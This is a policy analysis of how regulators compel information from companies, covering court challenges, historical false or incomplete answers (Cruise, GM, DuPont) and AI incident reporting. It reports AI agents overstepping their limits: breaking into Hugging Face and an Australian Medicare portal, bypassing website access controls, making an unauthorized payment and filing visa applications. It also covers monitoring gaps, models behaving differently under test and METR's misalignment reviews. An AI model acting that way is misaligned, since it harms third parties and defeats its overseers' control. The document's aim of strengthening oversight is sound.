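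To prove retaliation, a recipient has to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. The FTC disputed only the last point. The majority thought Judge Sooknanan had enough evidence of causation to justify a temporary block. Before he became chair, Ferguson had talked about investigating advertiser boycotts and "progressives" who fight disinformation. Senior staff he brought in had publicly insulted Media Matters, with one calling it "scum of the earth". The judges also stressed that the facts were very unusual and that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles" to winning outright.

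The FTC withdrew its demand to Media Matters on April 16, 2026, the same day it dropped NewsGuard's, and told the court that a settlement with three advertising companies had resolved the matter (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker). Media Matters (2026) announced on May 4 that the FTC had also promised never to send it a similar demand. Media Matters believes the agency was trying to avoid a damaging precedent after oral argument went badly. That seems likely. The withdrawal leaves the October order as the appeals court's most recent ruling in the case, and that order decided only what should happen while the appeal continued.

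Other recipients have had mixed results. In May 2026 a judge blocked FTC demands to two medical groups that support gender-affirming care, finding that the agency had probably retaliated against their speech (Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026)). The FTC then withdrew its demand to one of them and sued in Texas instead. The FTC's *Plaintiffs Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) argued that the injunction covered only that demand and couldn't stop a lawsuit. A recipient that defeats a demand may therefore still be sued, and the FTC may seek many of the same documents through the lawsuit.

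A judge denied NewsGuard's request for an injunction, finding that it had not shown irreparable harm. The D.C. Circuit heard NewsGuard's appeal on October 6, 2026 (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*), and does not appear to have ruled. In August a federal appeals court refused to treat President Trump's goal of ending gender-affirming care as an improper motive that could defeat a subpoena to a provider (ABC News' *Appeals court sides with Trump in fight over subpoena* (2026)). An official with a strong policy view can evidently still issue a valid demand.

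The Supreme Court has made it easier to get such a case heard. In April 2026, it unanimously held in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* that a state subpoena for donor information had injured a group's First Amendment rights before any court had enforced it, according to King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026). But Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* notes that the ruling gives recipients access to federal court but does not decide whether the subpoena is valid.

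Of the AI developers, Anthropic has the most obvious retaliation argument, because it has campaigned for AI regulation and Ferguson has publicly attacked AI companies' motives for doing so. Given *Media Matters*, a judge might take his remarks seriously.

Still, Anthropic would probably lose on the evidence now public. Its models had caused incidents, which gave the FTC an ordinary reason to ask questions. OpenAI received a demand on the same day, though it has taken different positions on regulation. Anthropic would also have trouble showing that the demand had deterred it from speaking, since it has kept publishing its views on AI risk. Internal FTC messages linking the demand to Anthropic's lobbying could reverse this assessment.

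The FTC can protect itself against court challenges by sending the same questions to every frontier developer and basing them on recorded incidents. Its officials should also avoid attacking the recipients' politics. They would lose nothing by holding back, and challengers would not have the kind of evidence that most damaged the FTC's case in *Media Matters*.

### How European courts differ

When the European Commission issues a formal decision requiring information from a company in a competition case, the company can challenge it in the EU's courts immediately, without waiting for enforcement. The deadline still applies during the lawsuit unless a judge suspends it.

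The courts look closely at the reasons the Commission gives for demanding information. In 2011, during a cartel investigation, the Commission sent a very long questionnaire to the German cement maker HeidelbergCement. The decision described the suspected violations only in general terms, although inspectors had first searched cement companies more than two years earlier. In March 2016 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, annulled the decision because the company couldn't tell what the Commission suspected or judge whether the questions were necessary. The Commission had already closed the cartel case the previous summer, so the ruling didn't spare the company any work.

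A request's breadth alone is a weaker ground for objecting to it. Qualcomm, an American chip designer, challenged a detailed 2017 request from the European Commission about whether it had sold chips below cost, arguing that the Commission was making it do the investigators' work. The General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected the challenge in 2019, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in 2021. The challenge failed because the Commission had explained what it suspected and its questions fitted that explanation.

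In 2020, Meta objected to a European Commission demand for every internal document containing certain search terms, including ordinary phrases such as "big question" and "not good for us". A judge granted Meta partial relief while the case continued, ordering that documents with sensitive personal information go into a secure data room, where a few Commission officials could examine them with Meta's lawyers present. The General Court dismissed Meta's challenges in May 2023, and Meta appealed. A similar data room would suit AI test results that are too dangerous to copy.

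The European Commission threatened Qualcomm with €580,000 and Meta with €8 million for each day of delay, far more than the FTC's $698. Penalties this large make companies answer a demand before contesting it.

These rulings concern competition law, but Article 91 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to state the purpose of a request. In *HeidelbergCement*, the judges expected investigators who already had much information to give more precise reasons. The AI Office could justify its first requests in August 2026 in fairly general terms. By December it had OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about their agents' break-ins, so any further request should identify the incident, the duty the company may have breached, and what its earlier answer left unclear.

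## When companies gave false or incomplete answers

A company that loses its court challenge has to answer, but it can still answer falsely or leave things out. This happens in four ways. Some companies state something their staff know to be untrue. Some omit a fact that they know and the regulator has asked for. Some keep such poor records that they give a wrong answer without realizing it. And some read the question narrowly enough to exclude an awkward fact.

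The table sorts nine failures in this way. The labels are partly a matter of judgment, because a company accused of an omission often replies that it understood the question differently.

| Company | Missing or wrong information | Kind of failure | What exposed it | Delay | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Its car had dragged a pedestrian | Omission | Video footage | 1 month | $2.1 million in total; California suspended its driverless permits |
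| General Motors | A faulty switch could disable airbags | Omission | A lawsuit, then the company | About 20 months | $35 million, then a $900 million forfeiture |
| General Motors | An engineer's explanation of a fatal crash | Lie or narrow reading | A freedom of information request | Years | None specifically |
| General Motors | Over a third of 107 answers | Omission | The missed deadline | Up to 88 days | $7,000 a day |
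| DuPont | A chemical passed from mothers to their babies | Omission or narrow reading | A lawsuit | Almost 20 years | $10.25 million for eight violations |
| Honda | About 1,700 death and injury claims | Poor records | The company | Up to 11 years | $70 million, including other reporting failures |
| TikTok | Figures on its parental controls | Poor records | The company | About 7 months | £1.875 million |
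| OnlyFans | The setting of its age check | Poor records | A supplier | 19 months | £1.05 million |
| X | Answers about child abuse material | Omission | The blanks themselves | Not known | A$610,500, which X contested |

### Cruise's crash reports

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

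The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, had ordered makers of self-driving cars to report such crashes within one day and update the report on the tenth day. On its form, NHTSA asked for a written account of events before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, the company's first two reports omitted everything the car did after it first stopped. Cruise described the dragging in a corrected report on November 3.

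NHTSA already had the evidence, because Cruise had sent it the full video on October 3, before filing the first report. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees had also tried to play the video on a call with the agency that morning, but the part showing the dragging failed to play, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

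Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why. In findings that Cruise published, the firm reported that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials. Cruise had planned to let the "video speak for itself" and expected officials to ask about what they saw. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence didn't establish that anyone had meant to deceive officials in those briefings.

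Cruise paid for this review, so its findings should be treated with caution. In November 2024 the company admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. The lawyers' finding and the charge can both be right, because the finding concerned the spoken briefings and the charge concerned the written report. A bad internet connection might explain why officials on a call missed something, but not why Cruise left the dragging off a form that asked for post-crash details.

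California's Department of Motor Vehicles had a similar experience. In an order reproduced by the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), it wrote that the footage Cruise showed it ended when the car first stopped. The department learned about the rest from another agency, and a spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that it was NHTSA. But Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video at these meetings.

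A Cruise employee also phoned an analyst at the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, and told her only that the car had stopped immediately and contacted Cruise's remote staff. The commission received the full video on October 19, two weeks after formally requesting information. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) notes that a company that omits essential facts can break the rule against misleading the commission, even if it didn't intend to mislead. A law on AI incidents should copy that rule, because a regulator can prove that a report left out a fact much more easily than it can prove that the company meant to mislead.

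Reports about AI agents could be incomplete in the same way as Cruise's. A developer might accurately report that an agent entered an outside server but omit that it then spent six hours copying files. An incident form should therefore cover everything the agent did until the developer regained control of it.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors (GM) had been through a much worse scandal a decade earlier. The ignition switch in several of its small-car models could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving, which cut the engine and could disable the airbags. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims.

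A carmaker must tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. GM staff had connected the switch to the airbag failures by the spring of 2012, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, but the company did not tell NHTSA about the defect until February 2014. In the meantime, staff kept their investigation outside the normal recall process, and GM personnel assured NHTSA at least twice that the company dealt promptly with safety problems. During that period, an engineer working for a Georgia family suing GM over their daughter's death discovered that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number.

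NHTSA sent GM a compulsory order on March 4, 2014, with 107 questions due on April 3. GM said it had answered nearly 65% of them by the deadline, according to Fox Business' *NHTSA Fines GM for Late Response to Questions*. It blamed the gaps on an unfinished internal investigation led by the lawyer Anton Valukas. In a letter quoted in Business Insider's *Feds Hit GM With $28,000 Fine For Not Answering Recall Questions*, NHTSA complained that GM hadn't given this reason before.

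NHTSA began fining GM $7,000 a day. Under their *Consent Order*, signed that May, the fine would run until GM handed over the Valukas report, due by June 30. If GM met that deadline, it would owe at most $616,000 for 88 days.

Some of GM's earlier answers were more troubling than missing ones because they looked complete, which made the problem harder to spot. Bend Bulletin's *Documents show GM as evasive* (2014), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, described the company's replies to "death inquiries", in which NHTSA asks a carmaker to explain a fatal crash. One inquiry concerned Gene Erickson, who died in 2004 when the Saturn Ion he was riding in swerved into a tree. A GM engineer concluded in an internal evaluation that the car had most likely lost power, which had disabled its airbags. A month later, GM told NHTSA that it had not assessed the cause.

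GM's answer looks much closer to a lie than to a narrow reading of the question, though GM could have argued that one engineer's evaluation was not the company's assessment. The driver, Candice Anderson, had pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide and learned only years later that she was not to blame. In other cases GM wrote that it "opts not to respond", so it evidently treated some questions as optional.

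An AI developer could give the same kind of answer if a regulator asked whether the company had "determined" why an agent escaped from a test. An engineer might have explained the escape in a chat thread months earlier while the formal review remained open. The regulator should instead ask what any employee had concluded, and when.

NHTSA shares some of the blame. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), GM sent the agency a state trooper's report in June 2007 that named the ignition switch as a possible reason the airbags had failed in a fatal crash. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report, but neither noted the connection. Agency staff told the auditors that, at the time, they hadn't been sure when the airbags were supposed to inflate.

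### DuPont and PFOA

The longest delay in the table involves PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon products. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a chemical company to "immediately inform" the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk.

In 1981 DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. By 1987 it also understood that tap water in homes near its West Virginia factory contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed. The EPA said in a memo justifying its later settlement with DuPont that the company had reported neither finding.

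In May 1997 the EPA used its powers under the factory's waste permit to request "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied a month later but again did not disclose the placenta study. The reply included some toxicity data, so it looked like a proper answer, and the EPA had no list of the company's studies to check it against. Of these cases, this is the closest precedent for a misleading answer to a one-off demand for information about AI testing.

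Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water, obtained the documents through his lawsuit and sent them to the EPA in March 2001. The agency didn't confirm until early 2004 that the 1997 answer had been incomplete. During settlement talks, DuPont delivered 41 boxes of papers. The EPA already had most of the information in them, but it found three rat studies from 1997 that it said the company should have reported.

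A spokesperson said DuPont had interpreted the reporting rules differently from the EPA, and the company admitted no liability, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). DuPont argued that the 1981 results merely confirmed what it had already reported from animal studies. That is a poor defense, because evidence from people is much more informative than from rats. But a developer could use similar reasoning to leave out a test in which a new model helped plan a cyberattack, arguing that an older model had already shown some of the same skills.

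### The EPA's amnesty for overdue reports

Other chemical companies had also been reading Section 8(e) narrowly. When a study found tumors in animals, some companies carried out a "weight-of-the-evidence" assessment, decided the chemical was probably safe overall, and reported nothing. The EPA insisted that they consider such findings for immediate reporting, because it wanted early warnings and would weigh the evidence itself. Companies complained that the EPA had changed its interpretation, and that the prospect of huge fines discouraged them from searching their old files.

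The EPA denied changing anything but offered companies a deal. Under its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), a company that searched its files and handed over what it should have reported would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to a total of $1 million. Companies had three months to sign up and about six more to finish, although the EPA (1991) soon allowed extensions for those with very many records to review.

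Several companies paid the maximum of $1 million, according to the EPA's later memo on DuPont. Each must therefore have handed over at least 67 overdue studies, or at least 167 if none of them involved people. Once a company reached the cap, further studies added nothing to its fine, so it had no financial reason to hold any back. The EPA probably gave up a lot in fines, but it got studies that it hadn't known to ask for.

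DuPont settled under the amnesty in October 1996 but still didn't hand over the 1981 placenta study. The EPA had changed the amnesty's terms so many times over five years that DuPont could plausibly claim the agency had waived penalties for unreported water contamination. A judge wrote that she was "having great difficulty making sense" of the documents, and the EPA limited its claim about the water contamination.

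An AI regulator could offer developers a similar deal for incidents they recorded but never reported, with a fixed deadline and a small charge per incident. It should put the terms in one document and not change them afterward. Like the EPA, it should keep full penalties for anything a company fails to disclose by the deadline. Otherwise, a company could use the amnesty to settle the minor cases and keep the worst one hidden.

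### Companies that didn't know their own data

Some companies misinform regulators because they don't know what is in their own systems. Carmakers must send NHTSA quarterly figures that might reveal a defect, along with every claim of a death or injury. In October 2014 one manufacturer admitted it had left out about 1,700 such claims. The inspector general's audit doesn't name the company, but the details match Honda, which blamed data entry and programming errors and agreed to pay $70 million. In late 2011 or early 2012, NHTSA staff had phoned the manufacturer about inconsistencies, but the agency took no action until the company admitted the omissions.

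A maker of recreational vehicles failed to send its reports for over ten years and blamed faulty software and poor internal communication. NHTSA discovered the problem in November 2004 but didn't open an investigation until September 2014. A company that fails to report for years may have made an honest mistake at first, but the failure is harder to excuse once a regulator has asked about it.

Carmakers also classified their own incidents, and NHTSA staff told the auditors that the companies routinely chose the wrong category. Some avoided the word "fire" and wrote "strange odor" instead. An AI developer could similarly record a break-in as "unexpected network activity", so that a search for security incidents wouldn't find it.

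In Britain, Ofcom found two more examples among online services. In 2023, for a report on child safety, it asked TikTok how many people used its parental controls. TikTok sent figures in September, warned Ofcom in December that they were wrong, and supplied accurate ones the following March. Ofcom criticized TikTok's internal checks and its slowness in correcting the error, and fined the company in July 2024.

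OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, used software to estimate users' ages from their faces. Its operator, Fenix, told Ofcom in 2022 and 2023 that anyone who looked younger than 23 had to pass a further check. The threshold was actually set at 20. Fenix learned this from its technology supplier in January 2024 and told Ofcom that month. Ofcom fined Fenix in March 2025.

An AI developer could easily repeat the OnlyFans error. Its policy might state that a monitor alerts staff whenever an agent's behavior scores above a certain level, while an engineer has set the actual threshold much higher to reduce false alarms. The employee who swears to the answer would probably have read the policy but not the software's settings, so a regulator should ask for both.

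In February 2023, Australia's eSafety Commissioner asked Twitter, as X was then called, how it dealt with child sexual exploitation material. The company left some questions blank and gave incomplete or inaccurate answers to others. When the Commissioner fined it, X argued that it didn't have to answer because Twitter had ceased to exist after merging into a new company, X Corp. A federal court rejected this argument in October 2024, and an appeals court agreed in July 2025. AI companies also merge and reorganize, so a demand should state that it binds any successor.

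### How the truth came out

Regulators noticed when answers were missing, but they rarely discovered on their own that an answer was wrong. NHTSA could count the questions GM hadn't answered, and the eSafety Commissioner could see which answers X had left blank. Bilott's lawsuit revealed what DuPont had left out, and a newspaper's request revealed GM's evasive replies about fatal crashes. TikTok, Honda and Fenix corrected their own errors.

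Regulators were better at catching false or incomplete answers when they had the underlying records. NHTSA could compare Cruise's written report with the video, and the EPA found the three rat studies once it had 41 boxes to search. In both cases, the company itself had supplied the records. Information sharing between agencies also helped California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

No whistleblower appears to have exposed any of these answers. This is surprising in Cruise's case because so many employees knew about the dragging. They may have assumed that officials had seen the whole video, or that someone else would mention it. A regulator shouldn't count on hearing from employees just because a fact is widely known inside a company.

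AI developers' answers may be harder to check than those in most of these cases. A car crash has witnesses and an injured person who may sue. If a model shows a dangerous ability in an internal test, there may be no outsider who, like Bilott, has a reason to go to court.

### Whether the penalties were large enough

GM's revenue in 2014 was about $156 billion, so the most it could have owed by June 30 for answering late equaled roughly two minutes of revenue. The $35 million fine for reporting the defect late was the legal maximum, which Congress later tripled, and equaled about two hours of revenue. Only the $900 million forfeiture, at more than two days' revenue, looks large enough to make an executive reconsider, and prosecutors obtained it for a long concealment that also misled customers.

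DuPont's penalty was a record for the EPA but a small fraction of what the law allowed in theory. The EPA calculated a maximum of $183.8 million for hiding the placenta study alone. It settled for much less partly because DuPont could argue that a five-year time limit applied. If a judge had counted only the days within five years of the complaint, the maximum for that study would have fallen to $16.6 million. Such a rule rewards a company for hiding something well, because the company isn't penalized for the years before the cutoff. In a law on AI reporting, the time limit should begin when the regulator discovers the omission.

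The EPA put the penalty for DuPont's incomplete answer to the agency's direct request at only $312,300. DuPont would have had little financial reason to answer fully if it thought disclosure might lead to lawsuits or restrictions on PFOA.

There is some evidence that the DuPont case changed other companies' behavior. The EPA said that reports of substantial risks had risen significantly since it filed its first complaint in 2004. But the agency was defending its settlement when it said this, and news coverage of PFOA may have made companies more cautious regardless of the case. Still, companies could see that the EPA was willing to sue over an old omission, which may have mattered more to them than the settlement amount.

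Cruise's fines were also modest. It paid NHTSA $1.5 million and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. California's Public Utilities Commission imposed its maximum fine of $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) reported as $7,500 for each of 15 days. The suspension of Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023 hurt the company more. Cruise halted its operations nationwide, and its chief executive left. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, although it gave cost and competition as the reasons.

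American AI developers don't need a permit to release a model, so a regulator has nothing similar to suspend. California's maximum fine of $1 million for failing to report an AI incident is less than what NHTSA alone fined Cruise over its account of one crash. The European Commission has more leverage because it can order a company to take a model off the EU market.

The reporting duties in these settlements may have been more useful than the fines. Cruise had to send NHTSA a report every 90 days on its software updates, its known traffic violations and the safety benchmarks it would use to decide when to scale back. For a year, GM had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue its investigators were considering, so it could no longer wait for a formal decision before disclosing an issue. An FTC settlement with an AI developer could require a similar list of unresolved safety concerns.

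### False answers that nobody discovered

We can't tell from these cases how often companies mislead regulators, because undiscovered false answers never enter the record. Suppose the nine failures in the table were all those discovered in one industry. There would have been ten false answers in total if people eventually discover nine in ten, but 900 if they discover one in a hundred. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of truthful answers, which nobody has counted.

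The discovered cases are probably unusual too. They tend to involve large companies, injured people and records that someone outside the company could obtain. The table doesn't show that companies are more likely to omit facts than to lie, because a convincing lie may take longer to discover.

Searches of old files suggest that there are more cases than the known ones. The EPA's amnesty brought in studies that companies had kept for years. When Cruise reviewed its past crash reports as part of its settlement, it found four more that needed extra detail, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. But Cruise did the review itself, and the consent order doesn't give the number of reports it checked, so even this search doesn't show how often reports were incomplete.

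NHTSA could have estimated one for carmakers by inspecting a random sample of their records. It had the legal power to do so, but officials told the auditors in 2015 that the agency had never used it. The head of its defects office said it relied on the "honor system".

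## Can the answers show what AI developers know in time?

An AI regulator that trusted developers the way NHTSA trusted carmakers would risk the same surprises. Even an honest developer can answer too late for the information to be useful, or leave out a failure it hasn't found yet.

### Deadlines and model releases

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and its successor, Fable 5.2, on November 9, according to its announcements. Suppose the FTC had served a Section 6(b) order about Fable 5 on launch day, with the 45-day deadline it used in the chatbot study.

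| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and receives the order |
| July 24 | Answers are due |
| September 24 | Daily penalties begin, if Anthropic contests every question, loses and still doesn't answer |
| November 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 |
| November 2027 | The FTC publishes its first findings, at its median pace of 17 months |

If Anthropic had answered on time, FTC staff would have had 108 days to use the answers before the newer model came out. Everyone else would have waited for the published report until a year after Fable 5.2 came out. A 45-day deadline is therefore short enough for a regulator that plans to act on the answers itself, but the report would describe a model that Anthropic had already replaced.

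OpenAI moves at a similar speed. In late June it was testing a model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family, and by mid-October GPT-6 Astra had become its flagship, as Forlini reported. Development may also be speeding up. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). If that continues, an answer about a model's abilities will go out of date in roughly half the time.

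By launch day, the developer has already approved the release and may have used the model internally for months, so an order meant to inform the release decision has to cover models still in training. Written orders are also too slow for an incident in progress, which the developer may not even know about. According to people familiar with the investigation, quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI didn't notice its agent's break-in at Hugging Face until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

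Some answers remain useful after a developer replaces the model they were about. A test score applies to one version, but the developer's safety team, monitoring system and approval process usually carry over to the next. A regulator that expects to wait months for answers should ask more of its questions about what carries over.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company's circumstances, as well as its models, can change before an agency publishes what it learned. Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbots, was one of seven recipients of the FTC's chatbot order in September 2025. It filed for bankruptcy 13 months later, on October 12, 2026, before the FTC had published anything from the inquiry.

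Several families had sued Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company said that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had helped leave it short of cash. "Regulatory engagement" may include the FTC's order, but the phrase is too vague to show that the study contributed to the company's failure.

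Two days after the filing, Oregon and a bipartisan group of other states warned the court of serious concerns about Character.AI's safety and privacy practices (Oregon Department of Justice, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*, 2026). The company was offering its models, its training data and its users' private conversations for sale. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) urged the judge to pause the sale until the court knew how the company had built those models and whether it had the right to use the data. The auction went ahead, and in early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval, and that accounts and data belonging to under-18s would not transfer.

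The FTC had demanded much of what the states and the judge needed, including which harms the company had identified before release and which safeguards it had rejected. FTC staff may have had those answers since late 2025, but a bidder or a parent could not read them. The study therefore came too late to inform the public about one of the seven companies it covered.

Bankruptcy doesn't cancel an order, and regulators can generally keep enforcing their rules against a bankrupt company. But the engineers who understand the records may leave, and whoever buys the models may not want the files on how they behaved in testing. When a company that has received an order goes bankrupt, the regulator's staff should write to the company at once about preserving its safety records, and ask the court to make any buyer keep them.

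### What unpublished material added

A timely answer can still mislead, even if every sentence in it is true. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report are the best evidence of how much difference unpublished material makes. Anthropic argued in the report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the part about misalignment, which means a model acting in ways its developer didn't authorize and wouldn't want. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no access to the company's staff or systems for the review. The FTC would have similar information if it demanded a single document.

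Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. However, they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

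A regulator with only the public version could have also concluded that the risk was low, but for the wrong reason. If good monitoring keeps the risk low, it may stay low as models improve, but it won't if the risk is low only because the models aren't capable enough to do much harm.

METR later had the private report and much other unpublished data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than anyone can manage. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

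Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the wording of the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but still by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

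The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but few readers would have guessed how close the estimate was to the threshold. If a regulator asks only whether the company has crossed the threshold, it will get a yes or a no, so it should ask for the estimate, its range of uncertainty and the threshold.

More access didn't make the evidence easy to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. But METR's researchers could at least see what the disagreement was about. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before METR published the report.

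An earlier METR review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, also mentions unpublished material worth requesting by the FTC. This includes an internal review of Anthropic's report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the questions from a survey of how staff used the models. The internal review seems especially valuable because it might record colleagues' objections to a conclusion before the company published it.

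Models may behave differently when they suspect a test, so even a true and complete account of the results can mislead.

### Failures that developers found late

Completeness is harder to achieve than accuracy, because a developer can't report what it hasn't found. In one of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October and classed as critical, an internal model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. According to Forlini, the AI model grading the work didn't consistently treat this behavior as a problem. OpenAI also didn't discover the unauthorized cryptocurrency payment that a model made on June 26 until September. It has since extended its monitoring for misalignment to all its training and evaluation traffic, so presumably it wasn't monitoring all of it before.

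Anthropic missed an incident even when it was looking for one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, then disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into outside systems three times. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to pick out 9.2 million for its Claude model to review. This wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

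If an Anthropic official had sworn on July 31 that a list of break-ins was complete, the official would have been honest, but the list would have omitted one of the four cases. That fourth case came to light because an outsider wanted the transcripts. A demand for information can therefore reveal slightly more than the failures a developer has already recorded, because someone has to search the files to answer it. How much more depends on whether the regulator asks for a search or only for a list.

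A late report doesn't always mean that the developer discovered the incident late, so the regulator also needs the date of discovery. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) says that Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 about visa applications that its model had submitted, one in May and 19 in August. Those dates alone don't show whether Anthropic took five months to notice the first application or noticed it early and didn't report it until October.

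### The Medicare breach under four kinds of demand

The best-documented delay is the Australian one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

Early on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get unpublished data from a health research institute, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after going back through "billions" of agent runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't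 hear about it until nine days after the email.

News of the breach therefore took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI didn't know about the breach. For at least 29 it knew but hadn't told Australia, and for the last nine the news was passing through the government. The table shows when each kind of demand would have revealed the breach to a regulator. Some of the orders are hypothetical, with dates chosen to give them a fair chance of revealing it.

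| Instrument | Would it have covered the breach? | When the regulator would have known |
|---|---|---|
| The FTC's 2025 chatbot order | No | Never |
| A broader one-off order, served June 22, with a duty to correct | Yes | By August 26 |
| California's 15-day incident duty | Almost certainly not | Never; by August 27 under a wider definition |
| The 72-hour duty in New York and Illinois | Almost certainly not, and it begins in 2027 | Never; by August 15 under a wider definition |
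| An investigative demand about all break-ins, served July 22 with 30 days to answer | Yes | By August 21 |
| The FTC's actual investigative demands of October 14 | Probably | After the public knew |
| Direct inspection of OpenAI's logs | Yes | June 19 at the earliest |

The chatbot order wouldn't have covered the breach because it applies to companion products talking to users, not to an internal agent sending commands to a government server. The broader order would have covered it, since it uses the sample specifications' definition of an incident, which includes any model acting outside its limits. But the order's 45-day deadline would have fallen on August 6, and OpenAI's first answer could honestly have omitted the breach. OpenAI would have had to disclose it only under the duty to correct an answer within 14 days, about two weeks before the email to Services Australia.

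The state laws would not have covered the incident because nobody died or was hurt, and it's hard to argue that reading a statistics server greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe. Even under a wider definition, the deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. A 72-hour limit would have produced a report only 12 days sooner than a 15-day limit, and neither would have shortened the 54 days before discovery. The report would also have gone to officials in California or New York, who would then have had to tell the Australian government.

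An investigator needs a reason to suspect something. OpenAI's July 21 disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in would have justified asking about every other system its agents had entered, and an answer due on August 21 would have included the Australian Medicare portal. The FTC sent its first known demands on October 14, almost three months after the disclosure. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) had already reported the Australian government's announcement on September 24.

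Inspection could have revealed the breach earliest because the evidence was in OpenAI's logs from the first morning, but an inspector would have had to find one run among billions. More realistically, an inspector would have asked in June which runs OpenAI monitored, and found the gap in monitoring but not the breach. The legal basis for inspection is also weak. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect records for defense purposes, but no administration appears to have used it to read AI test logs. The European Commission's power to evaluate a model lets it run new tests, which wouldn't show what an agent did in June.

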